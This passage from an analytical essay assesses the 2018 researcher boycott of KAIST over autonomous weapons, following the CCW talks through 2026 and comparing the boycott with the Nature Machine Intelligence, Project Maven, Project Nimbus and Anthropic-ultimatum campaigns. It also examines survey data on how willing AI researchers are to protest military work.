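An agreement signed in July 2025 comes closer to what the pledge ruled out. Hanwha Systems and more than ten partners, including KAIST, agreed to develop military AI that does not depend on foreign technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* reported that the company would start with air defence, and planned systems to analyse threats in real time and help commanders select weapons. Human control is probably meaningful if a commander has the time and information to reject the system's advice. Against a fast missile, though, the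 commander may have only seconds and approve whatever the system suggests. The report does not specify which part of the work KAIST would do.

In October 2026, South Korea's defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI hubs. KAIST will support one in Daejeon that works on agentic AI, or systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). The ministry has assigned automated target recognition to a different hub in Seoul.

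It is unclear what became of the joint centre. KAIST's chronology runs to November 2021 and does not mention the centre again after the 2017 agreement, although it records when another research institute changed its name. Hanwha had wanted the four projects finished by the end of 2018. The centre may have closed after completing them, or it may have continued under later agreements.

None of this shows that KAIST broke the pledge, which left it free to continue defence research. But no public check has confirmed that KAIST kept it. The lack of any reported breach in eight years offers little reassurance, because without inspectors outsiders would probably not have heard of one.

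There is also no public evidence that KAIST cancelled or redesigned a project because of the pledge. The ethics subcommittee and the policy may have made some researchers more careful, and KAIST may have privately turned down work. Still, there is much clearer evidence that the boycott changed what KAIST said about its research than that it changed the research itself.

### Adding urgency to the UN talks

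Walsh had also hoped that the boycott would "add urgency" to the UN talks that began on 9 April 2018. Twenty-two states then supported a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. By November 2026, 98 supported a legally binding instrument, according to the count in the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Support for legal rules had clearly become widespread, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a binding instrument could restrict some autonomous weapons without banning them all.

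The talks moved slowly. The CCW's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might take a more pessimistic view.

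Campaigners judged the outcome much more harshly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called it "an empty agreement" and said that autonomous weapons were already killing civilians. The ABC News report is more cautious, attributing to activists the claim that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts. Both accounts report that states did not commit to binding rules.

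*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the account is detailed. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

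Something similar had happened in September, when a group of government experts prepared a text for the conference. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had led the removal of several safeguards. One would have required a person to review targets selected by AI before an attack. If states had adopted it, critics of KAIST would have had at least one concrete test of human control.

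The boycott probably could not have prevented any of this. Shin could meet the researchers' demand alone, whereas any single government can block an agreement in the CCW. Russia and the United States did most to weaken the text, and they had little reason to care whether academics boycotted KAIST. The boycott may have brought the talks some publicity in 2018 and perhaps helped to build support among other states, but there is no good evidence that it sped up the talks.

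Tegmark and Løvold both want states to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, where no single country could block it. Governments did this with cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled. But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and South Korea has never joined the one on cluster munitions.

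## The boycott as a model for later action by AI researchers

Writers who mention the KAIST boycott tend to list it as one of several examples of AI researchers acting together. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge gave the most thorough account of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community*, which covers 2013 to 2019 and has three sentences on KAIST. He classifies the boycott as "intra-community organising", meaning pressure by AI researchers on other AI researchers, and discusses staff protests against employers separately.

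Belfield used two theories to explain why AI activists had done well. The first concerns epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about their subject. These communities are more persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. The second theory, about bargaining, holds that workers have power if a dispute harms their employer more than it harms them. AI specialists were so scarce that even inexperienced ones could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield concluded that the activists' success had depended on a shared culture and on this scarcity.

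AI researchers' shared culture fits the KAIST case much better than their scarcity does. The signatories did not work for KAIST, so they could not resign and leave it to replace them. In an appendix, Belfield treats employees, managers and the US government as "veto players", who must all agree before AI organisations work widely on military projects. The signatories had no veto, since KAIST's own researchers could have carried on without them.

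Belfield also doubted that the conditions would last. Universities were training more specialists, and newcomers might not share the outlook of people who had met for years at the same small conferences. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left their jobs. Activists could also tire. Two anonymous Google employees, protesting against a censored search engine for China, complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" as they fought one dubious project after another.

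Hsu reported that Bengio seemed to favour using research boycotts in future if necessary. He was concerned about more than weapons, and wanted people to keep a significant role wherever lives, well-being or dignity are at stake, including in decisions to keep someone in jail. Bengio cared most about educating people, so he could consider a boycott worthwhile even if the target ignored it. Walsh's case for boycotts depends on the next target giving in, because he took the "overnight success" at KAIST as proof of what scientists can achieve by speaking out.

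Hsu added that many universities would probably think twice before starting similar projects. This is plausible but hard to test, because a university that quietly drops a plan leaves no public record.

Others have cited the episode for different reasons. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarises work by Danit Gal, who treats KAIST's 2018 code of ethics for AI as a response to the protests. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues list the open letter alongside staff protests at Google. They describe the letter as a protest against a department that "merged academic and military research", which makes its demand sound much broader than it was. They want universities to supervise military funding as closely as many already supervise industry funding, with ethics training and administrative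 checks. They do not recommend more boycotts, and they say explicitly that universities need not refuse military funding.

Few works from 2025 and 2026 seem to cite the boycott. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) draws on Belfield, but its example from 2018 is the Google protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. The Maven protest is better known, and Google gave up actual work.

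### The precedent argument

The KAIST boycott can serve as a precedent only if the pressure produced the pledge, the pledge mattered, and later targets resemble KAIST in the respects that made it give in. A reader could accept the first two premises and still reject the third, because the next target might be quite different. The most important resemblance is probably that the target, like KAIST, would give up little by conceding.

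Four other campaigns help to show how common such targets are.

| Campaign | Target | Demand | Cost of conceding | What the protesters withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | A university | No autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control | A public statement | Visits and joint research | Pledge within a day |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | Springer Nature | No explicit condition; signatories wanted journals free to authors and readers | Subscription income from a new journal | Papers, reviews and editing | Journal launched |
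| Project Maven, 2018 | Google | Leave a Pentagon AI project | Renewal of a contract | Implicitly, their labour | Google did not renew, but later dropped its weapons promise |
| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Google and Amazon | Cancel a contract with Israel | Breach of contract, for Google at least | Implicitly, their labour | Google kept the contract |
| Anthropic ultimatum, 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Government business | Nothing explicit | OpenAI signed its own agreement |

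### The journal boycott

The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence* began on 28 April 2018, less than three weeks after Walsh called off the one against KAIST. Springer Nature planned to charge for subscriptions to the journal, although almost all research in the field was free to read. The signatories refused to submit papers to it, review for it or edit it. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who promoted the boycott, said it was meant "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with few resources, according to a *Science* report excerpted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018).

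Support grew quickly. Asian Scientist counted more than 1,600 signatories, among them Yann LeCun of Facebook, and by 15 May there were about 3,000, more than fifty times as many as had boycotted KAIST. The journal also needed what they were withholding, whereas a university can manage without visits from foreign professors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* still began publishing in January 2019, as planned.

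Conceding would have been expensive for Springer Nature. It would have had to abandon the journal or fund it another way, and researchers in other fields might then have made the same demand. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported that the company had just told investors how it used its brand to charge academics "premium" prices.

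The journal's editors replied that it "can co-exist" with free outlets and would connect different fields, so they could also look for authors beyond the people who had signed. Researchers also had more to gain from breaking this boycott, which could get them a publication with *Nature* in the title, than from breaking the KAIST boycott, which would only have let them visit the university.

The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018) noted that Dietterich's statement pointed to an older precedent. In 2001 the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* resigned together and founded a free journal. The editors did not need the old publisher's agreement because they could replace what it provided. Researchers can't stop a weapons project this way, because it could continue even if they started a better laboratory.

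### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had more success opposing Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, according to Belfield. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

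Google declined to renew the Maven contract, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the company cancelled it. Declining to renew was easier than cancelling because Google could let its existing obligations run out without breaking an agreement. To that extent Google's position was similar to KAIST's, but the company did give up further work it could have had.

The protesters, however, were in a very different position from the KAIST signatories, because Google depended on its employees every day and could not easily replace them. Belfield also thought that a company with many ordinary users was more sensitive to public opinion than one like Palantir, which relies on large clients. Most arms companies are more like Palantir in this respect.

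Google's 2018 AI principles, adopted after employees protested, included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. The company removed the promise in February 2025, though it may well have kept Google out of some military work in the meantime. Managers who adopt a policy under pressure can drop it once the pressure ends, and the employees who won it may have left by then. KAIST could drop its pledge in the same way.

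### Project Nimbus and the contract that rules out a concession

Project Nimbus is a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies published an anonymous letter calling on the companies to cancel it, because they feared that Israel would use the services against Palestinians. Google kept the contract, although it had given in to employee protests over Project Maven a few years earlier.

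Pi, Lichner and colleagues (*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, 2026) attribute much of the difference to the contract, which prevents Google from withdrawing its services. They think this made the protests ineffective.

Such a clause makes conceding more expensive, because the company would have to break a contract as well as lose future revenue. It also lets managers reply that they have no power to do what the protesters ask. A threat gives someone a reason to choose differently, so it has much less force against someone who has given up that choice by contract. Protesters would do better to act before the company signs, but they often learn of a contract only afterwards, as the KAIST researchers did.

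Google also had commercial reasons to keep Nimbus, and might have kept it without the clause. But a clause like this could make the KAIST boycott harder to repeat. A defence company worried about academic protest could ask its next university partner for a similar commitment. If protesters then wanted the university to withdraw, its president would be unable to end the boycott as easily as Shin did. The university could still promise not to build autonomous weapons, if the contract allowed it.

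### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum to drop contractual limits that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits.

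These employees asked for something close to what the KAIST boycotters had wanted, but their managers faced a customer that could punish a refusal. The department could also use competition among suppliers to its advantage. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost at once and said it preserved similar limits. Whether it did depends on the contract's wording, much as the value of KAIST's pledge depends on what "meaningful human control" means.

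The episode is an awkward precedent for boycotting a single institution. If one company refuses and another accepts, the military still gets the technology and the first company loses the business. KAIST did not face this problem because it kept its contract with Hanwha. Staff at several companies would need to act together to avoid it, and the letter was an attempt to do that.

### What made other campaigns succeed

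Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. Four ended within a year. These were over Stanford's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, the algorithm that graded British A-level students in 2020, and two chatbots. In each, the harm was immediate, people could see who was responsible, and the institution had an easy alternative.

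KAIST also had an easy alternative, but the harm was hypothetical and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone was planning it. The boycott still ended quickly, which suggests that an easy alternative may sometimes be enough by itself to end one.

Campaigns against an institution's core interests did much worse when the harm was still in the future. Pi and colleagues put the Nimbus protests in this group, together with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Bengio and Russell also signed that letter. They were at least as well known as in 2018, and many more people joined them, but a pause would have required the companies to stop their main line of work.

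The researchers looked for well-documented disputes of different kinds rather than sampling at random, so the 43 cases can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed. They are better evidence of what tends to go wrong. The researchers also recommend treating enforcement as a separate stage that needs continued pressure after an apparent victory. The KAIST signatories had little means of applying such pressure.

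### How many researchers would act?

Later action would also need researchers willing to take part. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019.

The respondents' views depended heavily on the kind of military work. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), they rated other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons −1.3 on average, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies −0.3, and military logistics 0.5. One in five strongly opposed the surveillance work.

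Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. For autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% corresponds to the figure of 31% of all respondents, which implies that roughly three-quarters of respondents opposed the work. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online. Fewer than 1% of the opponents said they would do nothing.

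They also liked what Google had done. Some 59% supported its decision to leave Maven, and only 9% opposed it.

These figures probably overstate what would happen. Respondents risked nothing by saying they would resign or threaten to, and the survey counted the two together. The people who replied were also more likely to work at universities than those who did not, so the sample is weaker evidence about company staff, whose resignations would matter most to the companies. Belfield cites some evidence about behaviour, from a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI said they had left a company over products they considered potentially harmful, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

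The survey records opinion shortly after KAIST and Maven, but before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both armies in that war have used large numbers of drones with varying degrees of autonomy, which may have persuaded some researchers that their countries need such weapons and alarmed others. A slightly later poll of the general public, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite, found that about 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons in 2020–21, but it does not show how AI researchers' views have changed.

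### Who still needs outside academics?

The KAIST signatories offered the university prestige and collaboration. Frontier AI companies mainly need the people who build their models, most of whom they already employ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

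Fifty-seven professors would be less than 0.1% of those who attend the conferences. If a company had 300 critical employees, 57 of them would be almost a fifth. An outside boycott can still embarrass a company, and professors can advise their students not to work there, but the students make up their own minds and the salaries are high. Maven is a much better model than KAIST for this kind of target. Even employees would lose some of their leverage if companies relied on AI systems for more of the work.

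Defence ministries may depend even less on famous AI researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons, like civilian robots, usually run small models on modest chips. Their example is Shield AI's V-BAT, a drone that can operate in swarms. Its listed computing needs match a commercial Nvidia module that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion. Many competent robotics groups could contribute to a weapon like this, so a ministry could replace those who refused.

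Universities remain the most promising targets, because they need outsiders to collaborate with their staff, examine their students and think well of them. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to draw more universities into weapons development and to concentrate AI funding on research with both civilian and military uses. A university that depends on such money could still promise, as Shin did, to keep humans in control, but it would have far more to lose than KAIST did if researchers asked it to give up the work itself.
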